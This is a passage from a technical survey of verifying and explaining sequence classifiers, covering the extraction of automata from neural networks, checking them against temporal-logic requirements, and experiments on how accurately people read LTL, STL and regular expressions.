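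None of these methods gives a readable program for a large language model used as a sequence classifier. Full programs exist for small transformers trained on one task, but only parts of larger models have been described. The practical way to describe how a large model as a whole classifies traces is still to query it and learn an automaton or formula from its answers.

### Can other people read the programs?

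The main experiments in these papers compare programs or rules with models. In these experiments, no one outside the research team reads a program and predicts what the model will do. The evidence for readability is the researchers' own interpretations and the number of lines or rules.

A short program can still be hard to read. Huang and colleagues extracted a four-line program from a transformer that recognises brackets nested up to four deep. The first line calculates the shares of opening and closing brackets, but the second is a function with no name or formula. They worked out from its outputs on 11 sample inputs that it allows another bracket to open while fewer than four are open, and allows the trace to end when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Without that explanation, a reader would have to repeat the analysis.

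Python code can be misread too. Someone who does not know the layout of Zhang and colleagues' sequences would probably think the running-total program adds numbers that are nine places apart in the input. Researchers could show people such a program with a few new inputs and ask them to predict its outputs, which would measure their understanding more directly than counting lines.

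## Checking the classifier against requirements

Besides reading a description, people can state a requirement and have software check whether the description meets it. If the description is a DFA, the check covers every trace, of any length, and produces either a proof that the requirement holds or a trace that breaks it.

### Searching for an accepted trace that breaks the requirement

Suppose the requirement is something that every accepted trace must satisfy. The check has four steps:

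1. Write the requirement as an LTLf formula φ.
2. Convert the negation, ¬φ, into an automaton. It accepts exactly the traces that violate the requirement.
3. Build the product of this automaton and the DFA, a machine that runs both on the same trace. Its states are pairs, and a pair is accepting if both of its members are.
4. Search the product for a path from the initial pair to an accepting pair. The symbols along the path form a witness, a trace that the DFA accepts and that violates the requirement. If there is no such path, the requirement holds.

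Step 2 negates the formula because its automaton is often nondeterministic, and swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of a nondeterministic automaton does not always give the complement of its language. If the requirement is already a DFA, this swap is enough. The number of state pairs in the product is at most the two state counts multiplied together, so the search is usually quick.

For the a-then-b classifier, take the requirement "c never directly follows a", or G(a → ¬X c). Its negation is F(a ∧ X c), which has a three-state automaton. The automaton is in n1 when the latest symbol is an a, moves to the accepting state n2 for good when a c directly follows an a, and is otherwise in n0. The product has five reachable pairs:

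| Pair | On a | On b | On c | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0, n0 (initial) | q1, n1 | q0, n0 | q0, n0 | no |
| q1, n1 | q2, n1 | q0, n0 | q2, n2 | no |
| q2, n0 | q2, n1 | q2, n0 | q2, n0 | no |
| q2, n1 | q2, n1 | q2, n0 | q2, n2 | no |
| q2, n2 | q2, n2 | q2, n2 | q2, n2 | no |

The only accepting pair would be q0 with n2, and no path leads there, so the requirement holds.

The requirement F a, "some a occurs", fails. The automaton for its negation, G ¬a, accepts until it reads an a, so the initial pair of the product is already accepting and the empty trace is a witness. The shortest nonempty witnesses are *b* and *c*. In the example of connections and certificate checks, these are logs of programs that never open a connection. Accepting them seems right, so the requirement is probably wrong.

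Other requirements state what a classifier must accept. For these, the software searches for a trace that the requirement covers but the DFA rejects. For example, the a-then-b classifier must accept every trace without an a, and it does, because b and c never lead out of q0.

A requirement can also be much simpler than the classifier's full task. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises valid XML documents. A DFA can't check that tags are correctly nested, but it can check that every opening tag is followed somewhere by a closing tag of the same name.

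### Replaying the witness on the network

If the DFA is the classifier, a witness shows a fault in the classifier. If the DFA came from a network, someone also has to run the witness through the network. The network breaks the requirement if it accepts the witness; otherwise, the DFA is wrong about this trace.

Suppose a network has learned the *a*-then-*b* rule correctly, but the extraction stopped at the two-state DFA that only requires a *b* somewhere after every *a*. This DFA fails the requirement "*c* never directly follows *a*" because it accepts *a c b*. The network rejects *a c b*, so the error is in the extracted DFA.

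Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, checked a network that modelled a car's cruise control and was 99.91% accurate on 16,000 test sequences. The requirement was that a brake event must come after an acceleration event, with no other brake event in between. Seven extraction runs each produced a DFA within 200 seconds. Five of these DFAs violated the requirement, but the network rejected every violating sequence that the check returned. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million sequences for each of the five DFAs and found no violating sequence that both the DFA and the network accepted.

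These DFAs were poor descriptions, since all seven exceeded the size limit before passing the equivalence test. But a good description can also produce false witnesses, because the search looks for any path to an accepting pair, however improbable the trace. A single wrong transition can be enough, even if random traces almost never use it.

### What a pass means

A DFA that meets a requirement also limits how often the network can violate it. Let R be the set of traces that the network accepts, H the set that the DFA accepts, and P the set that meets the requirement. The check has shown that H lies inside P. A violation by the network is a trace in R but outside P, so it is also outside H. The network accepts this trace and the DFA rejects it. Every violation is therefore a disagreement, which gives

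Pr(R \ P) ≤ Pr(R \ H) ≤ Pr(the network and the DFA disagree)

where R \ P means the traces in R that are not in P. If the DFA has passed the random equivalence test, the last probability is below ε with confidence 1 − δ, and so is the probability of a violation. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove this result.

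The bound covers any number of requirements at once, because it depends only on how often the network and the DFA disagree. The middle term also shows that disagreements matter only when the network accepts and the DFA rejects. If the DFA accepted everything the network accepts, showing that the DFA meets the requirements would prove that the network does too. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* describes an algorithm whose automaton is guaranteed to accept all the traces it learned from, but the guarantee does not extend to other traces.

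As with LEXR's queries, the bound can be weak because ε is a share of all random traces. If the network accepts 2% of them and ε is 1%, up to half of the traces it accepts could violate the requirement.

A check can also pass even though the network has rare faults. For example, the correct a-then-b DFA meets the requirement "c never directly follows a", but the network in which LEXR found a late b violates it.

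The bound gives no protection against an attacker, who needs only one violating trace and will search for it instead of drawing traces at random. It also applies only to the distribution used in the test. If every trace is at most k times as likely in real use as in the test, the bound becomes kε. Real logs differ so much from random strings of symbols that k can be large enough to make the bound useless.

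### Learning an automaton of the errors

Mayr and colleagues also developed a way to check a network without first describing all of it. They use L\* to learn only the violations, R \ P. The answer to a membership query is yes only if the network accepts the trace and the trace breaks the requirement. The requirement can be any program that tests one trace at a time, such as a parser for a grammar or even another network.

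If L\* ends with a DFA that accepts no traces and passes the random test, then with confidence 1 − δ, a fraction less than ε of traces violate the requirement. If the DFA accepts any trace, the network certainly violates the requirement, because L\* creates an accepting state only after a query gets a yes answer, and the trace in that query is a real violation. The DFA then approximately describes the network's errors.

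For example, suppose a network allows any number of c's between an a and its b, but the a-then-b rule requires the b to come immediately after the a. The error automaton has five states. The shortest trace it accepts is *a c b*, and its loop on c shows that the b can come arbitrarily late.

In this example, L\* starts by querying the empty trace and the three one-symbol traces. None is a violation, so its first DFA accepts nothing, and the random test has to find the first error. If it finds none, the method has done little more than test the requirement on random traces. The method helps most when there are errors to describe.

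The two papers report these checks:

| Network | Reported accuracy | Requirement | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 99.91% | Brake only after accelerating | no |
| Online shop | 100% | No purchase with an empty cart | yes |
| Online shop | 100% | No two purchases in a row | yes |
| File-system logs | 98.35% | No normal log has a symbol seen only in abnormal ones | yes |
| File-system logs | 98.35% | Two given symbols occur at most five times in total in a normal log | no |
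| DNA sequences | 100% | Every accepted sequence has a TATA box | no |
| One type of bracket | 100% | Brackets balance | no |
| Two types of bracket | 99.65% | Brackets balance | in some runs |

Mayr and colleagues planted the online shop's faults in its training data to see whether the method would find them. One error automaton shows that a customer can open a session, list the products and buy with an empty cart. In Mayr's earlier experiment with an online shop, most of the extracted DFAs did not show a fault of this kind. An error automaton is less likely to miss it, because a DFA that accepts nothing misclassifies every violation the test samples.

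The file-system classifier labelled no abnormal log as normal in a test set of 33,600 logs. Yet every run found traces that it labels normal although they contain symbols seen only in abnormal logs. These traces may not matter in practice. The classifier is a language model that labels a log normal if it assigns the log a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁷. Even a model that gave all 29 symbols equal probability would assign every four-symbol trace a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, so very short traces can pass whatever they contain. An engineer would have to determine whether such short logs occur.

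The DNA result is also hard to interpret. A TATA box is a short stretch of DNA, rich in T and A, that helps mark where a cell starts reading a gene. The network had learned from real human sequences, but the check used random strings of 50 letters. A network that rejected nearly all random strings would pass whether or not it could recognise a TATA box.

For the network with two types of bracket, at least three of five runs finished in time at each setting, and one of them found a violation. When errors are rare, a single run that finds no violation is therefore weak evidence that the network meets the requirement.

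The method can also compare two networks by treating every trace on which they disagree as an error. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on a small regular language and another on part of that language. They found no violations when they checked whether each network accepted only traces in the language. Comparing the networks still revealed differences, including that the second network rejects the empty trace. A developer could use the same comparison to find what changed between two versions of a classifier.

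### Using the requirement to guide extraction

Property-directed verification combines extraction and checking in one loop. It first appeared in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), and adapts black-box checking, an earlier technique for systems with finitely many states. The loop works as follows:

1. L\* proposes a DFA based on the network's answers.
2. The software checks this DFA against the requirement.
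3. If there is a witness, the software runs it through the network. If the network accepts it, the loop ends with a real violation. Otherwise the witness goes back to L\* as a counterexample.
4. If the DFA meets the requirement, a random test looks for traces that the network accepts and the DFA rejects. Any such trace goes back to L\*. If there is none, the loop ends with a pass, and the bound from the previous derivation applies.

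False witnesses improve the DFA instead of misleading the user. The DFA can stay small because it only needs to be accurate where accuracy matters for the requirement.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs trained on 30 random DFAs, with 138 requirements. Each requirement allowed every string in the intended language and usually others, so every violation was a mistake by the network. They set both ε and the tolerated risk to 0.0005 and gave each check ten minutes.

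| Method | Requirements with a mistake found | Average time | Average witness length | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing of the requirement | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract a DFA, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting a full DFA first was the worst choice. Those DFAs averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for property-directed verification. Random testing found the most mistakes, but a person would struggle to see what is wrong with a trace of 111 symbols.

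The speed difference between random testing and property-directed verification is less meaningful. Random testing used a formula that requires about 16.6 million traces for a pass, while the first random test in property-directed verification needs about 16,600 for the same ε and risk. Random testing probably ran to the time limit on all 16 requirements where it found nothing, and those runs alone would account for about 70 of its 92 seconds.

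The choice of test traces in step 4 also affects how many mistakes the method finds. It found 109 with traces drawn from the current DFA, 94 with ordinary random traces, and 30 with a search guided by the network's output. But drawing traces from the DFA changes the distribution, so the bound on violations then applies to the new distribution.

A small DFA can also show that a mistake is part of a pattern. One witness was *a b c e e*, and its first four symbols form a loop in the DFA. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop from 1 to 100 times before the final *e*, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 traces. They call such a pattern a faulty flow. Their software looks for loops along each witness and reports a faulty flow if the network also misclassifies more than 20 of the 100 traces made by repeating a loop. It found one for 81 of the 109 witnesses.

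They also applied the method to adversarial robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to every trace within a certain edit distance of a given trace. All the networks they tested passed, but their definition allows violations with a total probability below ε among all random traces. The traces within five replacements of a 50-symbol trace over a two-letter alphabet make up only about two in a billion of the traces of that length, so every network would meet the definition for such a trace with ε = 0.01. A meaningful test has to sample from the slightly changed traces, as the two random-testing methods in their comparison do.

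### Certain bounds for models that generate sequences

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, replace statistical bounds with bounds that are certain to hold. They study transformers that generate sequences rather than classify them. For each input, their software builds a tree of possible outputs. It follows every next symbol with a probability of at least 0.5%, within limits on depth and total probability, and records the remaining probability as unexplored. The total probability of the violations in the tree is a lower bound on the true probability of a violation, and adding the unexplored probability gives an upper bound.

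One of their models plans the steps for manufacturing a part. After training on 15% of the possible parts, it was 100% accurate on the test parts when it always chose the most probable next step. But software often samples from a model's probabilities instead. The tree of outputs left an average of 9.3% of the probability unexplored, and no output in it had its steps in the wrong order. The average probability of a wrong order was therefore at most 9.3%, but it may not be zero. With 70% of the parts in training, this limit fell to 2.6%.

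When the tree contains a violation, the software finds the most probable one. A version trained on only 1% of the parts could start a plan with *5-axis grinding*, a finishing operation, before the part had its basic shape. This plan had a probability of 0.35%.

The other model generates molecules as text, and an existing chemistry program checks whether each one is valid. For 110 of 200 prompts, the tree contained no valid molecule. For the other 90, complete outputs had an average total probability of 24.8% and valid molecules 8.4%, so about two-thirds of the complete outputs, weighted by probability, were invalid. The bounds are certain only for the inputs that the software examined, whereas a check of a DFA covers all inputs.

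### Finding the smallest change that gets a trace accepted

A DFA can also help explain why a single trace was rejected. Shvo and colleagues look for the accepted trace with the smallest edit distance from the rejected one, which is the fewest single-symbol insertions, deletions and replacements. They use Wagner's 1974 algorithm, whose running time grows with the square of the number of states. The edits form a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the trace would have had to differ to be accepted.

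Finding the fewest edits that make the DFA accept a trace is a shortest-path problem. Each node in the graph pairs a position in the trace with a DFA state. Keeping the next symbol adds 0 to the path's length, and each edit adds 1. The path starts at the beginning of the trace in the initial state and must reach the end of the trace in an accepting state.

Shvo, Li and colleagues describe a five-state classifier for the malware family DroidDream in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization (Abridged Report)*. The classifier rejects one log that it would have accepted if the system call *getuid32* had occurred instead of *writev*.

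There can be several nearest traces. The a-then-b classifier rejects *a c b*, and six accepted traces are one edit away:

- *a b*, *a b b* and *a b c b* have a b directly after the a;
- *c b*, *b c b* and *c c b* no longer contain an a.

In the certificate example, the first group suggests the program should have checked the certificate at once, and the second that it should never have opened the connection. Software that returns only one of the six gives an arbitrary answer. It could instead report all of them, or let the user penalize edits more heavily when they make no sense in practice.

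This kind of explanation applies only to the DFA. If the DFA came from a network, the edited trace has to be run through the network too. In DISC, the final label depends on all the DFAs, so an edited trace can still get a different label.

### Adding a rule to a classifier

The product also makes it possible to change a classifier. Shvo and colleagues write a new rule as a DFA and take its product with the classifier. The result accepts a trace only if both do, so every trace it accepts satisfies the rule.

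Suppose someone adds the rule "some a occurs" to the a-then-b classifier. The product has four reachable states, because q0 splits into a rejecting state for traces without an a and an accepting state for traces in which every a has its b. The new classifier rejects *b*, *c* and the empty trace, so it misclassifies any acceptable logs in the training data from programs that never open a connection.

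Shvo and colleagues warn of this risk and recommend checking the modified classifier against the dataset. In DISC, the developer should also re-estimate the DFA's error rates, because the final label depends on them. The product of the two DFAs can only remove traces from the accepted set. To make a classifier accept more traces, the developer can take the union instead, which accepts any trace that either DFA accepts.

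A developer can add a rule to a neural network in a similar way, by running the rule's DFA alongside the network and accepting a trace only if both accept it. The combined classifier always follows the rule, even if nobody has an accurate description of the network. The traces that the rule newly rejects are exactly the network's violations, so an error automaton approximately describes what the rule will change. If the error automaton includes traces that the classifier should accept, the rule needs correcting before the developer adds it.

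## How accurately people read temporal logic

A formula helps people check a classifier only if they read it correctly. Researchers who learn temporal formulas often call them interpretable, and Siu and colleagues looked for evidence of this. They searched a scientific database for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, and none had anyone other than its authors interpret a formula.

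Camacho and McIlraith make the same claim in the title of their paper on learning LTL formulas. They measured how well the formulas classify traces, but not how well people read the formulas. Two experiments have tested how well people read STL, and several have tested LTL or LTLf.

### Judging whether rules guarantee a win

Siu and colleagues ran the first STL experiment with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the others came from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. Participants earned more for each correct answer.

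The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red agent, and the red agents never move. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of STL rules that limits what the blue team can do. They chose one of three answers:

- the rules are valid, because every plan that follows them wins;
- the rules are invalid, because no plan can follow them;
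- the rules are invalid, because some plan follows them and loses.

Suppose the rules require only that blue have the flag within 20 steps and be home with it within 40. A direct route may win, but if the map has a red agent, blue may also be able to run into it and lose without breaking either rule. In that case, the third answer is correct. To find it, a participant has to look for a losing plan as well as a winning one.

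Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the 60 positions in the experiment had valid rules.

People leaned towards answering "valid". More often than not, they were right when the rules were valid and wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that some participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer, whose main job is to notice when a specification permits something bad.

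The experiment also compared three ways of presenting the rules. Some participants saw the STL formula in their questions, others saw an English version with one condition per line and nested parts indented, and others saw a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. The English version had no unfamiliar symbols, so such symbols cannot be the whole difficulty.

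Formula size had no significant effect either. The formulas contained between 17 and 49 symbols, and there was only a slight trend towards more errors on larger ones.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher accuracy (0.28). Participants rated their own familiarity, but Siu and colleagues lowered some ratings after reading participants' explanations, because a few had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. After this correction, 13 people had ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5. Their accuracy varied widely, and they were highly confident and no less confident when they were wrong. Across all participants, confidence was only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher for correct answers, so it was a weak indicator of whether someone had read a formula correctly.

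### Constructing examples before answering

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tested a possible remedy in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024). They asked people to draw example paths before judging the rules, because educational research has found that students often learn more when they do something with the material instead of only reading it.

The 55 participants played a simpler game, in which one blue agent must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a motionless red agent. Each person judged ten sets of rules, answering either that blue always wins or that blue can lose. The formulas had 43 to 97 symbols.

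The control group only gave answers. Two other groups also had to support each answer by drawing paths that followed the rules. They drew three winning paths for "always wins" and one losing path for "can lose". In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the rules.

| Group | People | Stopped trying | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
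| Drew paths, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The accuracy figures exclude people who stopped trying and four who thought aloud in a separate version of the experiment. Overall accuracy was 65%, and every group did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. With about 15 people per group and scores that typically vary by 15 points, a true gain of 10 points would often go undetected.

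The paths people drew may explain why drawing them helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules. When the rules did allow a loss, people who answered wrongly had drawn rule-following paths more often than people who answered correctly. Someone can draw three winning paths that follow the rules and miss a fourth that follows them and loses, so drawing paths correctly can reinforce a wrong answer. Some of those who answered correctly had drawn a losing path that the rules forbid, so their evidence did not support their answer.

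One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, and if the rules made that impossible, they checked whether it could still miss the 30-step limit. They were searching for counterexamples, as software does when it checks a DFA against a requirement.

Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, as it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this relationship was stronger on the questions they got wrong.

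The average scores, 45% in the first experiment and 65% in the second, do not show that people did better in the second, because the first offered three answers and the second only two. Guessing would score 33% in the first and 50% in the second. Participants covered about 18% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score in the first experiment and 30% in the second. These adjusted figures are not comparable either, because the experiments differed in other ways. The first gave no credit to someone who recognised that the rules were invalid but chose the wrong reason. The second excluded people who stopped trying, and it used longer formulas but a simpler game.

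### Common misreadings

Both STL experiments required people to understand a formula and work out what it implies in a game. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand formulas more directly in *Little Tricky Logic*. Their questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, more than one of which could be on at once. People had to decide whether a trace satisfies an LTL formula, describe a formula in English, or write a formula for an English sentence.

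The team started with software that let 90 students write questions for one another, because experts often overlook what beginners find hard. They then gave a selection of the questions to 57 more students and to 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL. Finally, 11 students answered similar questions while explaining their reasoning aloud, which helped separate real misunderstandings from slips. The team compiled a catalogue of misconceptions, which Greenman and colleagues extended to LTLf in their later study of finite traces.

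The table shows five misreadings, each with a trace that the formula and the misreading classify differently. Commas separate the positions in a trace, and "none" marks a position where no light is on.

| Formula | Misreading | Trace | Formula is | Misreading is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red U blue | Blue may never come on | red, red, red | false | true |
| red U blue | Red must go off when blue comes on | red, red and blue | true | false |
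| X X X blue | Blue is on in all of the next three positions | none, none, none, blue | true | false |
| red → X blue | The rule applies at every position | none, red, none | true | false |
| G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) | Red may come on, go off and come on again, and the trace may end there | red, none, red | false | true |

The first misreading of until was very common. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud made it when describing formulas, and so did two researchers. It would cause trouble with the property of the coffee classifier that the agent visits no restroom before H2, H3 or the coffee machine:

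¬restroom U (H2 ∨ H3 ∨ coffee)

The formula requires the agent to reach one of the three places, but someone who reads "until" this way would think it allows a trace in which the agent never leaves hallway H1.

The second misreading of until probably comes from English. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues give the example of a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. Most people would expect the motor to stop there, but the formula *on U destination* allows it to keep running. In logs with one symbol per position, this misreading of a U b makes no difference, because a and b are never true together. It can matter when the left side is a longer formula. In the coffee example, the misreading would require the agent to be in a restroom and at H2, H3 or the coffee machine at the same moment, which is impossible.

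Beginners sometimes think that the next operator, X, covers a stretch of time. Three students took blue → X X X blue to mean that blue stays on for three more states. It actually means only that if blue is on at the start, it is on three states later. This mistake may be easy to correct, because hardly anyone made it in the later rounds of the 2022 study.

The last row of the table shows a problem specific to finite traces. Each time red is on, the formula requires it to be on again two positions later, and this repeats without end. A finite trace has to end, so the formula is true only if red never comes on. Seven descriptions did not reflect this, including one from a participant at a research symposium on LTLf. The formula looks like a description of a blinking light, which is roughly what it means on infinite traces.

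Some experienced people also assumed an "always" that wasn't there. The formula red → X X X red applies only if red is on in the first position, but four researchers described it as if it began with G. Each researcher saw three of the five formulas, so only about 17 of the 29 would have seen this one.

Learned formulas are easy to misread in this way, because the smallest formula that fits a sample may lack an "always". For example, F a → X b fitted the six sample traces of the a-then-b classifier. It constrains only the second symbol, but a reader who expects a general rule about a and b may mistake it for one.

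### Error rates for students and researchers

The next table shows how often people were wrong when describing and writing formulas. The LTLf groups answered most of these questions twice, once for LTL and once for LTLf, and their figures combine both sets of answers.

| Group | Logic | People | Wrong describing a formula | Wrong writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | LTL | 57 | 23% | 47% |
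| Researchers, 2021 | LTL | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students thinking aloud, 2022 | LTL | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students, after the lecture | LTL | 24 | 39% | 63% |
| AI students, 2023 | LTL and LTLf | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| AI students, 2024 | LTL and LTLf | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium participants, 2023 | LTL and LTLf | 24 | 20% | 34% |

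The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The embedded-systems students, for example, had harder questions after the lecture than before it. But within every group, people made more mistakes when writing formulas than when describing them. Judging a single trace was easier still. The AI students misjudged 2–3% of traces and the symposium participants 8%. The embedded-systems students misjudged 27% before their lecture and 20% after it.

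The symposium's error figures may seem surprisingly high for a gathering of leading researchers on finite-trace logics, but the conditions may partly explain them. Participants had 15 minutes during a conference, though some finished later, and only 11 said they knew LTLf in particular. The AI students had just had lectures on both logics and answered the questions as homework. The symposium results are probably a better guide to how well specialists read a formula quickly than to how well they can read it with time and care.

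However, the figures for describing formulas may understate how often people misunderstand them. A person can translate red U green as "red is on until green is on" without knowing whether green has to come on or whether red has to go off. Greenman and colleagues added the questions about traces to their 2022 study partly for this reason.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers about traces and found that people did better than in the STL game, but had more difficulty with traces that violate a formula than with traces that satisfy it. One of the three groups was not significantly more often right than wrong about the violating traces. The tendency to say yes therefore seems to affect simple questions about a single trace as well as questions about a whole game.

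Errors in writing matter for verification, because a checking tool tests whatever requirement it receives. When asked to write that red is on exactly once, 14 people in the later study gave the formula

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This formula means that red is on at some point and never again, but red may have been on earlier. If an engineer uses the same pattern to require exactly one payment in a log, a classifier that accepts logs with two payments can pass the check, and the tool will report a proof.

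### Practising with known misconceptions

The catalogue has a use in teaching. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes LTL Tutor, a free website that gives people practice questions and feedback. Users either choose the formula that matches an English sentence or decide which traces satisfy a formula.

The software creates wrong answers by changing a correct formula in ways that match known misconceptions. For instance, "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later" is G(e → F h). Three of the wrong answers it can generate are:

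- e → F h, which lacks "always";
- G(e → h), which lacks "eventually";
- F(e → h), which uses "eventually" in place of "always".

A user who picks the first formula probably assumes that "always" applies even when it isn't written. The software shows a trace on which the chosen formula and the correct one differ. After five wrong answers, it also explains the user's most likely misconception, and later questions focus on that user's weak points.

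By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The missing "always" accounted for 29% of the mistakes, more than any other misconception. These percentages partly reflect the tutor's design, because it can remove the "always" from any formula that has one and repeats the kinds of question a user gets wrong. The 2025 paper does not report whether people read formulas more accurately after using the tutor. The tutor teaches LTL on infinite traces, so it does not cover the difference between strong and weak next.

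### Judging traces instead of formulas

People judge single traces more accurately than they describe formulas, so software could let them work with traces alone. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* with PICK, a program for people who ask a language model to write a formula and need to know whether the result is what they meant.

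PICK starts with several candidate formulas. It finds traces that some candidates accept and others reject, and shows them in pairs to the user, who says whether each trace fits the English description. It drops a candidate after two answers that conflict with it, and stops when one candidate has enough support or none is left.

For the LTL experiment, the team recruited 50 people online without requiring any knowledge of LTL. They saw three English descriptions but no formulas. The candidate formulas were the correct one and wrong ones written by participants in the two studies by Greenman and colleagues. The process ended with the correct formula in 56% of cases. In the earlier studies, people trained in LTL had written a correct formula for the same descriptions 43% and 44% of the time.

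The two groups did different tasks, so this result doesn't show that the novices understood LTL better than the trained people did. The trained people wrote a formula from nothing, while the novices judged traces to choose among candidates that always included the correct formula. The novices did significantly better on only one of the three descriptions, the one where red is on exactly once. Many of the trained people had made the mistake described above, which a few traces with two red lights would have exposed.

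The process takes many judgements, even for short formulas. Prasad and colleagues report a median of 8 with three candidate formulas, 10 with seven and 13 with nine. In 44% of cases, it did not end with the correct formula. Examples make the task easier, but people still misjudge some of them.

### What the results mean for learned formulas

The STL results are the most discouraging, but the task behind them is also the least like reading a learned formula. Participants had to consider every plan that the rules allow in an unfamiliar game. When people can state the requirement formally, software can do this search for them, as it does with the product of two automata. Hurley and colleagues chose a simple winning condition so that every question had a definite answer, and treated it as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to write down. For such intentions, a person still has to work out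 what a formula permits, and the bias towards approval is a real danger.

The best evidence on whether people understand a formula is how often they make mistakes when describing one. In most groups of people with some training, the error rate was between 15% and 24%. The formulas were short, and many learned formulas are no simpler.

More training would probably help, but the studies give little indication of how much. Most participants in the STL experiments had only a short introduction, and Hurley and colleagues held a single session. Siu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Vinter on Z, another formal specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. A company that relies on people to approve formulas may therefore need experienced readers. It should also test them, because the specialists in the first STL experiment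 were just as confident when they were wrong.

The overall averages are fairly precise, with margins of error of about five points in each STL experiment. Because the samples were small, the comparisons between groups, formats and sizes are much less precise, and a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect.

Neither STL experiment found that size made a significant difference, despite the common argument that smaller formulas are easier to read. But their smallest formula had 17 symbols, so they did not test whether a formula of size 5, such as G(a → X b), is easier to read than one of size 20. The LTL studies show that people misread even very short formulas, so making a formula small does not guarantee that readers will understand it.

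None of these studies compared reading a formula with trying to understand a neural network. Siu and colleagues' results count against the claim that people can validate a system just by reading its formula. But people might predict a network's answers from its weights far less accurately than they judged the STL rules, in which case a formula would still be an improvement.

A practical response is to test the reader along with the formula. Software can apply the tutor's method to a learned formula, generate its likely misreadings, and find a short trace that separates each one from the correct reading. For G(a → X b), four traces would cover several common mistakes:

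| Trace | Correct answer | Misreading that gives the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| c a c | reject | The rule applies only to the first symbol |
| a c b | reject | The b can come at any later point |
| b a | reject | An a at the end needs no b |
| b | accept | There must be an a, with a b after it |

The reader would classify the traces before seeing the answers. A wrong answer would reveal a specific misunderstanding, which the software could then explain. The reader should also try to find a trace that the formula accepts but the classifier ought to reject. People in both STL experiments tended to miss such cases when they looked only for examples that worked.

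## How people perform with regular expressions, diagrams and plain language

People often misread temporal logic, so a classifier's description might be easier to read correctly in another notation. In the STL experiment, participants did not do significantly better with an English version or a decision tree than with the formula. Experiments on regular expressions have found larger differences between notations, especially between text and diagrams.

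### Text and diagrams

Blackwell, in *SWYN*, compared four ways of showing the same regular expression:

- the conventional notation;
- procedural text, which gives instructions in English;
- a declarative diagram, which groups the parts in boxes;
- a procedural diagram, which participants read as a flow chart and which resembles the state diagram of an automaton.

In the style of the procedural text, the a-then-b rule would be "find at least one, possibly more, of the following: either b, or c, or the sequence ab". This version leaves out the empty trace. Blackwell used only the plus sign, which means one or more repetitions, because the star often confuses beginners when it matches nothing.

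The 39 participants were postgraduates at Oxford and Cambridge who had never used regular expressions. Each worked through twelve pages, three for each notation, and timed themselves with a stopwatch. Each page had one expression and five strings, and participants marked which strings the expression matched. The pages came in pairs with similar structures but different subjects, such as postcodes and car registrations, so that Blackwell could compare two notations on nearly the same problem.

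Some correct answers went against everyday knowledge. One expression for telephone numbers also matches 0044 1223 303, which is too short to be a real number. Like someone checking a classifier, participants had to report everything the expression accepts, including strings it shouldn't.

| Notation | Mean time per page | Errors | Time on first page | Wrong on first page | Time on last six pages | Wrong on last six pages |
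|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional expression | 117.6 s | 60 | 198 s | 64% | 104 s | 47% |
| Procedural text | 106.7 s | 48 | 207 s | 44% | 82 s | 37% |
| Declarative diagram | 86.1 s | 48 | 110 s | 25% | 77 s | 47% |
| Procedural diagram | 86.2 s | 38 | 123 s | 9% | 71 s | 27% |

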